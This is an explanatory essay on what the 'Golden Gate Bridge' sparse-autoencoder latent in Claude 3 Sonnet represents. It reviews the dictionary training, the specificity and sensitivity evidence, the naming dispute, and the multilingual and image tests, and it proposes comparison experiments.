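# What the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet represents

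## The latent and the dictionary it comes from

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a single unit in a network that Anthropic researchers trained to break down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. Its label, 34M/31164353, means unit number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the unit responds to descriptions of the bridge and references to it, and that Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge when they forced the unit to a very high value. The paper dates from 21 May 2024 but did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until May 2026.

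These results don't settle whether the latent is how Sonnet represents the bridge. The answer depends largely on what kind of object the latent is and how training produced it.

### Tokens, the residual stream and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Claude is a transformer, a type of network that passes each vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the word "Bridge" also contains information that earlier layers have brought over from the words before it.

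The individual numbers in the vector have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that follow would give an identical model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about word vectors and extends it to the residual stream. The paper's hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space. If two concepts are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Recognising a bridge can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as long as the result is represented linearly, as an amount along a direction.

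A space with $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition is the use of these extra directions to represent more concepts than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network that had two dimensions to represent five properties of its input. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

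Packing properties together this way causes interference, because one active property looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare properties seldom occur together, so according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), they can be packed in with the least interference. The Golden Gate Bridge is absent from nearly all text, so one would expect a model to store the concept this way.

That is only an expectation. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Two years later, Templeton and colleagues still described the theory as useful but little tested, and thought it plausible that some concepts are represented by multidimensional shapes rather than single directions.

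### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, the activation at any token is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and neither the directions nor the amounts are known in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover both. Templeton and colleagues first rescaled all activations by one constant, so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions $D$. Their encoder then computes, for an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and each latent $i$,

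$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The encoder vector $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i}$ works as a template. The better the activation matches it, the larger the result, and the bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ sets how good the match must be before the latent responds at all. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that did respond:

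$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents and $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that it contributes. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity, the loss, small on average over the activations:

$$\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i} \rVert \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

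The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on activity, which drives almost all latents to zero at any given token. The team set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty relative to the error, to 5.

The factor $\lVert \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i} \rVert$, the length of the decoder vector, prevents training from lowering the penalty merely by rescaling. If the penalty counted $f_i$ alone, training could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero with no gain in sparsity. Anthropic's earlier recipe prevented this by holding every decoder vector at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the informal notes that record the new recipe, dropped that constraint and put the length into the penalty instead, which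 the team believed was its most important change. The product of activation and length stays constant when one halves and the other doubles, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. For the same reason, the "activation" of a latent in the Sonnet work means this product, and its direction means the decoder vector scaled to length one.

A latent therefore consists of an encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Texts that activate 34M/31164353 are evidence about the encoder vector, while what Sonnet writes when someone forces the latent on is evidence about the decoder direction. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in the same notes, describing the units as "representations" when seen from the input and "actions" when seen from the output. The loss above covers only the input side and doesn't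 measure what the model goes on to do with the activation.

Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, addressed the resulting worry in those notes that the directions might make sense to people but fail to capture the abstractions the model computes with. Lindsey trained an autoencoder on a four-layer transformer, set the activations of its latents to zero or doubled them, and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other perturbations. The latents had considerably more effect than expected by chance. Anthropic labelled the result preliminary, and it is an average over many latents in a tiny model. It makes it less likely that autoencoder directions in general are by-products the model doesn't use, but it is very weak evidence about any single direction in Sonnet.

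### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton and colleagues studied the finetuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers used, version 3.0, released on 4 March 2024. They worked on the residual stream halfway through the model. It is smaller than the hidden layers inside each block, which they also considered, so working with it takes less compute. They expected to find abstract concepts at that depth. They also chose the residual stream because a model may spread one concept over several layers, and the residual stream adds up the contributions of earlier layers, though not those of later ones.

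They trained three autoencoders, or dictionaries, on these activations.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A latent counts as dead if it was never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Most latents in the dictionary that contains the bridge latent are dead by this definition, leaving about 12 million live ones.

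In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% is therefore unexplained by any latent, and some of Sonnet's information about the bridge could be in that remainder.

The list of latents does not cover all of the model's concepts. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Frequency explains much of the gap. In tests on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary became more likely than not to contain a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the 34M dictionary, that is roughly one mention in twelve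 million tokens. The bridge has its own latent partly because people write about it often enough.

The autoencoder's training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data. It contained no images and no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format that Sonnet normally handles. The example texts that the team displays for each latent come from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections that also lack this format. The experiments on the bridge latent use both pictures of the bridge and chat prompts, two kinds of input that were absent from the autoencoder's training text.

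Anthropic has since moved to other designs. An L1 penalty weighs more on strong activations than on weak ones, so an autoencoder trained with it systematically underestimates how active its latents should be, a defect called shrinkage. In a later replication, Anthropic found a significant benefit from Gated autoencoders, which determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) then described a recipe with JumpReLU, a function that sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its penalty levels off as activations grow, and a further small penalty on inactive latents reduces the number of dead ones. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation of a software library for such networks, also rates JumpReLU as state of the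 art. The bridge latent comes from the older design, and a newer autoencoder trained on the same activations might well have learned a bridge latent that is active on a different range of inputs.

### Four chosen latents and two claims

Templeton and colleagues introduced 34M/31164353 as one of four latents meant to show that interpretable latents exist in a model of this size. The others were a latent for brain sciences from the same dictionary and two from the smallest dictionary, one for transit infrastructure and one for monuments and popular tourist attractions. The team picked all four because they had straightforward interpretations, which made automatic scoring more reliable, and warned against taking them as representative of latents in general.

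The team found latents mainly by running a prompt about a concept and seeing which latents responded most strongly. A latent found using the bridge's name is bound to respond to that name, so its responses to inputs not used in the search are better evidence of what it represents.

For each of the four, the authors set out to establish two things:

1. When the latent is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the context. This is specificity, which they tested by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the activating texts.
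2. Intervening on the latent's activation produces relevant behaviour. They tested this by clamping, that is, by fixing the activation at a chosen value while the model runs.

The claims do not cover sensitivity, meaning how reliably the latent is active when the text does concern the bridge. The authors found this harder to measure and offered only a basic check. The omission matters because a latent can satisfy both claims while responding to only some of the references to its concept, with other latents responding to the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a simple case in a smaller model. One latent responded almost exclusively to apostrophes, so it was highly specific, but it missed some apostrophes, and two other latents covered those in contexts such as "I'll" and "don't".

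### Three readings

On the **concept reading**, the direction of 34M/31164353 is how Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the bridge is the topic, later layers use the amount along this direction to treat it as that particular bridge. Anthropic leaned toward this reading in the announcement that accompanied the paper, arguing from the success of the interventions that such units are "likely to be a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". In the more cautious abstract of the arXiv version, Templeton and colleagues concede that they lack rigorous methods for deciding whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

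On the **association reading**, the direction correlates with the bridge and pushes the output towards it, but the model does not use it to represent the bridge. This could happen because the dictionary's training loss favors any direction that helps reconstruct activations with little sparsity penalty. A blend of San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing might do that whenever the bridge comes up, even if no later layer uses the blend as a unit. Adding a large amount of the same blend to the activations would still turn a conversation towards the bridge.

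According to the **shared reading**, the latent is one of several that carry the representation together, much as the three apostrophe latents split their cases among them. Latents can also share a representation through composition. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together would be enough to pick out New York City. They suspect that clamping usually requires values outside the natural range because they change one latent at a time, when several related ones would normally be active together.

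What counts as representing a concept is partly a philosophical question, but the three readings also predict different experimental results. Suppose someone ablates the latent, setting it to zero at every token, and asks Sonnet which strait the Golden Gate Bridge crosses. If the concept reading is correct, answers about this bridge should get worse, while answers about the Brooklyn Bridge should not change. If the association reading is correct, there should be little or no change. If the shared reading is correct, answers about the Golden Gate Bridge should get somewhat worse, and much worse if the partner latents are also set to zero.

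A null result would count heavily against the concept reading, but it would not be decisive, because information about the bridge could still reach the output through the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues ran ablations and found latents whose removal changed the model's next word as expected, but the cases they describe concern a speaker who wants to be alone and the basketball player Kobe Bryant. For the bridge latent, they instead report the effects of turning it up.

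## Which texts activate it, and how strongly

The Golden Gate Bridge latent, 34M/31164353, gets its name from the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues ranked texts by activation and printed five examples from the top 20. In one, somebody wants to see the bridge before sunset. Another mentions the park beside it, and a third describes a different structure that people often compare with it. All five contain the bridge's name, so they would fit a latent for the phrase as well as a latent for the bridge. Because they are extreme cases, we can learn little from them about the texts that activate the latent only weakly.

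### The rating test

In earlier work on a one-layer model, Anthropic measured specificity by picking latents that matched a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and calculating how likely those tokens were when each latent was active. This doesn't work for a bridge, which a text can describe without using any particular word. For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead drew roughly 1,000 activations of the latent from the text they had trained the dictionary on. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, then rated how well the proposed description matched the text at each activation.

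| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage, judged against ordinary internet text |
| 1 | It relates to the passage but not to the part near the highlighted words, or relates only vaguely |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted words, or relates to the text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

The team plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation and checked some of the ratings by hand. Opus rated texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the label. According to the paper, the strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. As activation weakens, the texts become less specific to the bridge and also include related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

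The results for strong activations rule out some simple alternatives. If the latent mixed several unrelated topics, some of its strong activations would have scored 0. If it represented suspension bridges or San Francisco in general, the Brooklyn Bridge or the city's cable cars should have activated it about as strongly as the Golden Gate Bridge does.

The result does not rule out the association reading. As an example of the blend described earlier, with invented numbers, suppose the encoder vector is the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, one each for San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing, and the bias is −1.5.

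| Topic of the text | Directions present | Match | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | all three | 3 | 1.5 |
| Alcatraz | San Francisco, sightseeing | 2 | 0.5 |
| Brooklyn Bridge | suspension bridges, sightseeing | 2 | 0.5 |
| A San Francisco tax office | San Francisco | 1 | 0 |

This latent contains nothing particular to the Golden Gate Bridge. It would still respond most strongly to the bridge and weakly to other landmarks and bridges, which is the pattern Templeton and colleagues describe. A latent that tracks a dedicated bridge direction could produce the same pattern if that direction overlaps with Sonnet's directions for related landmarks.

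### Why it is active on other texts

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations and do not choose between them.

The strength of an activation might represent Sonnet's confidence that a concept is present. A passage about an unnamed bridge in California would then activate the latent a little, and the activation would rise once the text made clear which bridge it was. Alternatively, the latent might activate strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on related ideas. "Scaling Monosemanticity" mentions that the latent appears to be weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. Both explanations are compatible with the latent representing the bridge, since a representation can vary in strength.

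Some weak activations may also be errors from the autoencoder, since this design might not separate neighbouring concepts cleanly. Such errors would not be evidence about Sonnet. Interference between overlapping directions would instead arise in Sonnet itself, making it hard for the model to activate the bridge direction on exactly the right texts.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may be slightly wrong. "Famous sights of San Francisco, above all the bridge" would fit the strong activations about as well, and some of the weak ones better. This kind of error would be easiest to see at low activations.

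Text that activates a latent weakly is often still related to its main concept. The transit latent from the smallest dictionary responds strongly to trains, tunnels and ferries, and weakly to repair instructions that specify which through-holes to use for particular parts. But the team does not consider very weak activations especially meaningful. It had observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without increasing reconstruction error much.

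### The dispute over the name

Soon after the paper came out, a researcher who posts as Robert_AIZI and had trained sparse autoencoders with another team objected to the latent's name, which he compared to calling water "the drowning liquid". In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, he argued that the latent matches its label only at very high activations, which he estimated "from an eyeballing of the graph" to be less than 10% of all its activations. He also read Anthropic's own ratings as showing that the text at the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge.

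If he read the plot correctly, related landmarks cannot explain most of the weak activations. A passage about Alcatraz is at least vaguely related to the Golden Gate Bridge and should score 1 or 2. A median score of 0 would mean that at least half of these weak activations are on passages with no recognisable connection to the bridge. Interference and faults in the autoencoder explain this better than graded confidence or related ideas.

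His figure is a rough estimate from a picture, and it depends on how the team drew its sample, which the paper does not specify. A uniform sample would contain strong and weak activations in their natural proportions, but a sample with equal numbers from each level of strength would contain too many strong ones, so their true share would be even smaller than it appears in the picture. The team did sample by level for the example texts in its online browser, dividing the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and drawing texts at random from each. Robert_AIZI complained that this display hides how rare the strong activations are, and suggested printing each interval's share of activations beside it.

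A low share by count doesn't rule out a very selective latent, because the bridge is a rare topic. Suppose, using invented rates, that one token in a million refers to the bridge, and that the latent is active on all of these and on one in 100,000 of all other tokens. It would be inactive on 99.999% of irrelevant tokens, but it would still have about ten wrong activations for every right one, so only about 9% of its activations would fit the name.

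Templeton and colleagues' main answer, already given in the paper, is that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. A commenter on Robert_AIZI's post similarly argued that removing small activations does some harm to the model's predictions, but less than removing large ones, so one should weight each activation by its strength before calculating what share fits the label.

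The choice of weighting makes a large difference. Take an invented sample of 1,000 activations, in which 80 have strength 8 and concern the bridge, while the other 920 have strength 0.5 and do not. By count, the bridge accounts for 8%. By strength, it accounts for

$$\frac{80 \times 8}{80 \times 8 + 920 \times 0.5} = \frac{640}{1100} \approx 58\%.$$

One could also argue for weighting each activation by the square of its strength, since the autoencoder's error is a squared distance and removing an activation of strength $f$ moves the reconstruction by a distance of $f$. The share would then be about 96%. By measures like this, most of what the latent adds to the reconstruction can concern the bridge even when most of its activations do not.

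Activation strengths cannot show how much Sonnet uses the latent's weak activations. On two prompts unrelated to the bridge, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the strength of each active latent and the effect of ablating it. Attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each latent's effect, correlated with the ablation effects at about 0.81. Activation strength is therefore a poor guide to which latents matter for a given output, and weighting by strength assumes a closer connection. The comparison was between different latents, so a single latent may still have more effect when it is more active.

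The same commenter accepted part of the objection. Later parts of a model compute with the activations of earlier parts, and they may use the weak ones too. If a later unit added the activity of the bridge latent to that of a latent for positive sentiment, someone who understood the bridge latent only at high strength would misunderstand that unit whenever both inputs were weak. The commenter added that a concept might be present in the weak activations of several latents whose labels don't mention it. This would be a version of the shared reading in which latents that nobody would call bridge latents carry some of Sonnet's information about the bridge.

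The dispute matters more for detection than for steering. Robert_AIZI granted that steering works, since it sets a latent to a high value, where the label is accurate. The public demonstration used ten times the maximum. Detection is harder because an alarm that sounded whenever a latent for code errors was active at all would give too many false positives, while one with a high threshold would miss real errors. In reply to the commenter, he suggested treating a latent as active only above about half of its maximum, and asked how many tokens would then have any active latent.

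The evidence supports the label "Golden Gate Bridge" well when the latent activates strongly, but poorly when it activates weakly. The latent could still represent the concept of the bridge if Sonnet's later layers largely ignore the weak activations. Testing this would require removing only those activations and checking whether Sonnet's predictions change.

### How much a high rating proves

The rating test relies on a language model to judge whether a description matches a text. Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with neurons, the individual units inside Sonnet's layers. They took 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, had Claude 3 Opus write an explanation for each, and tested how well Opus could use the explanation to predict activations on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Random latents also scored higher than neurons from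 the preceding layer on the rubric from 0 to 3.

Neurons are one possible baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a harder one, a network that has learned nothing. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual streams of several versions of each model:

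- the normal trained model;
- a version in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals in each weight matrix;
- a version with random weights that kept the trained word vectors;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, basing each description on texts that activated the latent. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then read texts with marked tokens and used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

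In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to chance. In small models, random networks scored lower, so the gap between trained and random was wider. This agrees with an earlier Anthropic result, in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

One likely reason is that a latent can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. In a random network, each word still has its own fixed vector, and traces of it survive through the layers. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent that is active on one word, and "the word *serendipitous*" describes such a latent very well. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect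 if the latents there were more abstract, but in the random models it tended to be smaller and did not grow in this way.

The comparison makes a high score from Opus weaker evidence that Sonnet learned a concept, but it is a weaker objection to the bridge latent in particular. "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" are ordinary words, so a latent for any one of them would often respond strongly to texts about something else. To respond strongly only to the bridge, the latent must at least depend on a combination of words. It also responds to descriptions in other languages, which share few or no words with the English ones. Heap and colleagues tested averages over sampled latents in much smaller models, and accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation.

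Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, partly by repeating the tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Two of the metrics failed badly enough that Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate autoencoders. The others were also noisy and weak at distinguishing better autoencoders from worse ones. A small difference between two automated scores is therefore weak evidence.

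### The missing measurement of sensitivity

The ratings cover only texts on which the latent is active, so they don't measure its sensitivity, meaning how reliably it activates on texts about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving sensitivity largely unmeasured. First, it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias. If researchers or a model write the test texts, they will tend to be typical ones that name the bridge outright, and the latent will look more reliable than it is. Second, a latent may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it would be inactive on many texts chosen to fit the label because the label is too broad. Their basic check used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The latent was strongly active on every example, but an encyclopedia's definition is a very typical text about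 the bridge.

To avoid part of the problem, Robert_AIZI proposed searching a large collection of ordinary writing for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation at every occurrence, including passing mentions, lists, addresses and jokes. The activation should be measured at the word "Bridge" or later, because a language model processes text from left to right and at "Golden" has no access to the words that follow. If the latent were inactive at many occurrences, that would support the view that several latents share the bridge's mentions, since Sonnet presumably still recognises the bridge in those texts and something else must carry the information. Activity at nearly all of them would count against that view, although the test would not cover descriptions that omit the name. Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders cannot run this test without Anthropic's help.

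Researchers have since measured sensitivity for thousands of latents in open models. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided the problem of inaccurate labels by using no labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. In preliminary trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general. This supports the second reason Templeton and colleagues gave.

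The main analysis used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. From a sample of 10,000 latents, 2,061 remained after filtering. Most of these had good sensitivity, but some that were easy to interpret did not. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24).

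A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor passages. To check this, human judges compared new texts with a latent's activating passages without knowing where the new texts came from. They called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% of passages that really had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. Most of the failures were therefore real gaps in the latents' coverage.

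Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. All seven types of autoencoder that the team tested showed this decline, and the plain ReLU type, which includes the bridge latent's dictionary, was consistently among the less sensitive. The bridge latent's dictionary is far larger than those tested and comes from a different, much larger model, so the trend may not hold for it. Still, the trend gives no reason to assume that the bridge latent's sensitivity is close to 1.

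The method has limits that matter for this latent. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 usable examples in two million tokens, and a latent for one bridge may activate too rarely to qualify. They also excluded latents that often stopped activating when the passage was cut to about 20 words, which removes many that depend on longer context. They counted any activation as a success, however weak. If very weak activations mean as little as Templeton and colleagues believe, a stricter threshold would give lower sensitivities.

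Large dictionaries can produce such gaps through a known mechanism, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied in *A is for Absorption*. It can occur when concepts form a hierarchy, as mathematics and algebra do. If an autoencoder has a latent for algebra whose decoder direction already includes the general direction for mathematics, it can reconstruct an algebra text with that latent alone and avoid the sparsity penalty for activating the mathematics latent too. The mathematics latent then doesn't activate on algebra, even though every text that does activate it is about mathematics. Something similar could happen to the bridge latent. If the 34M dictionary also had a latent for, say, the construction of the Golden Gate Bridge in the 1930s, 34M/31164353 might not activate on texts about the construction, while all its activations on other texts might still score 3 on the rubric.

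## Other languages and images

Templeton and colleagues made one basic check of the sensitivity of 34M/31164353, which also tests whether the latent responds to more than the bridge's English name. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English parentheticals, because such articles often give the English name in brackets. They then compared latents by their average activation over each sentence. The bridge latent had the highest average in all six languages.

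Averaging over a sentence favours latents that stay active. In a made-up example, a latent that reaches 6 on five tokens of a thirty-token sentence and 0 elsewhere averages 1, the same as a latent that stays at 1 throughout. A latent for Chinese text or encyclopedia style might well stay active throughout. The team also found that the strongest latents on a prompt often concern syntax, punctuation or particular words. Since the bridge latent ranked above all such latents, it was either extremely active at the name or also active on much of the rest of the sentence.

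### Six names for one bridge

| Language | Name in the sentence | Relation to the English name |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 金門大橋 | Translation, literally "gold gate great bridge" |
| Japanese | ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ, also 金門橋 | Transliteration of all three words, then a translation |
| Korean | 골든게이트 교, also 금문교 | Transliteration of "Golden Gate" with the Korean for "bridge", then a translation |
| Russian | мост золотые ворота | Translation |
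| Vietnamese | Cầu Cổng Vàng, also Kim Môn kiều | Translation, then the Vietnamese reading of the Chinese characters |
| Greek | γεφυρα γκολντεν γκειτ | The Greek for "bridge" with a transliteration of "Golden Gate" |

A detector for the English string "Golden Gate Bridge" would not match the bridge's name in other languages, whether they translate its meaning or spell its sound in another script. Even the Vietnamese name, which uses the Latin alphabet, has no word in common with the English one. By the middle of the model, Sonnet must have turned six very different sequences of tokens into activations that all match one encoder vector.

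The latent might still be detecting a name, by responding to the combination of the ideas gold, gate and bridge. Such a detector would respond to the Russian and Chinese names. It would not respond to the Greek name, "γκολντεν γκειτ", which has no meaning in Greek, unless Sonnet had already connected it with the English words. But the Greek sentence goes on to call the strait "χρυση πυλη", which is ordinary Greek for "golden gate", and the Japanese and Korean sentences add translated names of the bridge. All six sentences therefore contain a translation of "golden gate" somewhere. To rule out such a detector, one would have to look at the activation on the transliterated name before the translation appears.

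A single latent covers all six names, which suggests that Sonnet's activations for them already have a good deal in common. The latent might instead have learned a list of unrelated names. An encoder can do this if its vector is the sum of six separate directions, one per name, because any of the six will then activate the latent. But the decoder has only one direction with which to reconstruct them all. If the six directions were equally long and at right angles to each other, a single decoder direction could recover on average only a sixth of their squared length. Training would therefore tend to favour separate latents for any names common enough to get one.

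The six languages are not independent tests, though, because some of the names are related. The Japanese name, 金門橋, uses the same characters as the Chinese one, and the Korean 금문교 and Vietnamese Kim Môn kiều are readings of those characters. The sample is also small. Even if the six texts had been randomly selected from texts about the bridge, a latent that responded to only 61% of such texts would have about a 5% chance of responding to all six ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$).

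### Pictures of the bridge

Sonnet accepts images as well as text. Models of this kind generally convert an image into a series of vectors and pass these through the same layers as text tokens, so researchers can apply the dictionary's encoder to these vectors too. Templeton and colleagues found that images of the bridge activate the latent, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

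The image check is in one respect better evidence about Sonnet than the language check. The dictionary's training text probably contained some Chinese and Russian, so training could have fitted the encoder vector to those languages, but not to pictures, which the team calls "dramatically off-distribution" for the dictionary. For a picture to activate the latent, Sonnet must turn it into an activation that matches a template learned from text. It is hard to see how a quirk of the dictionary's training could produce that match.

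The team ranked latents by how strongly they responded to a picture of the bridge. Some latents were strongly active on many pictures regardless of what was in them, so the team excluded every latent that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Among the rest, 34M/31164353 ranked first. The next two, 34M/25347244 and 34M/23363748, respond in text to descriptions of places and things in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers. The fourth, 34M/7417800, responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

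The bridge latent only had to be inactive on the picture of Taylor Swift to pass the filter. That picture would remove latents for pictures in general and perhaps for people, but few latents for bridges, water, hills or red structures. A picture of the Brooklyn Bridge would have been a much stricter filter, since it would probably also have removed latents for suspension bridges in general. The paper doesn't give the bridge latent's rank before filtering.

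The runners-up show that Sonnet recognised more than the bridge's shape and colour. A photograph of the bridge doesn't normally contain a phone number, so the activity of the second and third latents suggests that Sonnet had placed the scene in San Francisco. But the runners-up also fit the association reading. The picture evidently activated latents related to the city and to sightseeing, and if Sonnet represents those topics the same way for pictures and text, the invented blend from the previous section would respond to the picture too.

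We also can't tell how often the latent responds correctly to pictures. The team picked its image examples by hand rather than at random, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, an online collection of free media. It also had a tool for finding images that strongly activate a given latent. This is a reasonable way to find out what a latent can respond to, but it doesn't let us estimate how many pictures of the bridge fail to activate the latent, or how many pictures of other things activate it. Claude 3 Opus's ratings of the latent don't help, because the team drew the rated activations from the dictionary's training text.

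Another latent in the same dictionary passed a test that seems harder. It responds to discussions of backdoors in code, meaning hidden ways into a program, and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These objects don't look alike, so a latent that responded only to a particular shape or colour would probably miss some of them. Photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge nearly all show the same reddish towers and cables, so a latent for red suspension bridges would respond to most of them even if it carried no information about which bridge they showed.

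### The missing comparisons

Besides naming the bridge, the Wikipedia sentences mention the strait, San Francisco or its surroundings, and that the bridge is a suspension bridge. Translating these sentences changes the words but keeps all of these topics. Finding out which topic the latent responds to requires changing the topic while keeping as much else as possible the same.

The table gives the results one would expect from three kinds of latent. The middle column gives the activation of the invented blend, which is at most 1.5.

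| Text | Latent for the name in any language | Blend of city, suspension bridges and sightseeing | Latent for this bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tides in the Golden Gate strait | Strong | 0 | Weak or none |
| The Bay Bridge in a San Francisco guidebook | None | 1.5 | Weak or none |
| Lisbon's red suspension bridge in a guidebook | None | 0.5 | Weak or none |
| A guidebook description of the Golden Gate Bridge that never names it | None | 1.5 | Strong |

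The Golden Gate strait was named about ninety years before the bridge opened in 1937, so a nineteenth-century account of ships entering the bay can mention the Golden Gate without referring to a bridge. If such a text activated the latent as strongly as text about the bridge does, "Golden Gate" would be a better label. Weak activation would be harder to interpret, because "Bridge" very often follows "Golden Gate" in modern writing, and Sonnet might represent the bridge as a likely continuation.

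The **Bay Bridge** connects San Francisco with Oakland, and its western half is a suspension bridge. A guidebook passage about it has every ingredient of the blend, so a latent for the blend would respond as strongly as it does to the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge itself should respond much less. This comparison separates the two possibilities more sharply than any other in the table.

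The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is a red suspension bridge over the Tagus that people often compare with the Golden Gate Bridge. It would be most useful as a picture, because it looks similar but is in a different city. One of the five top-activating texts printed in the paper is about a bridge with similar colouring, probably this one. That passage names the Golden Gate Bridge to compare the two, so strong activity at the name is expected. It then turns to who built the other bridge, where the latent's activity should fall if it follows the current topic.

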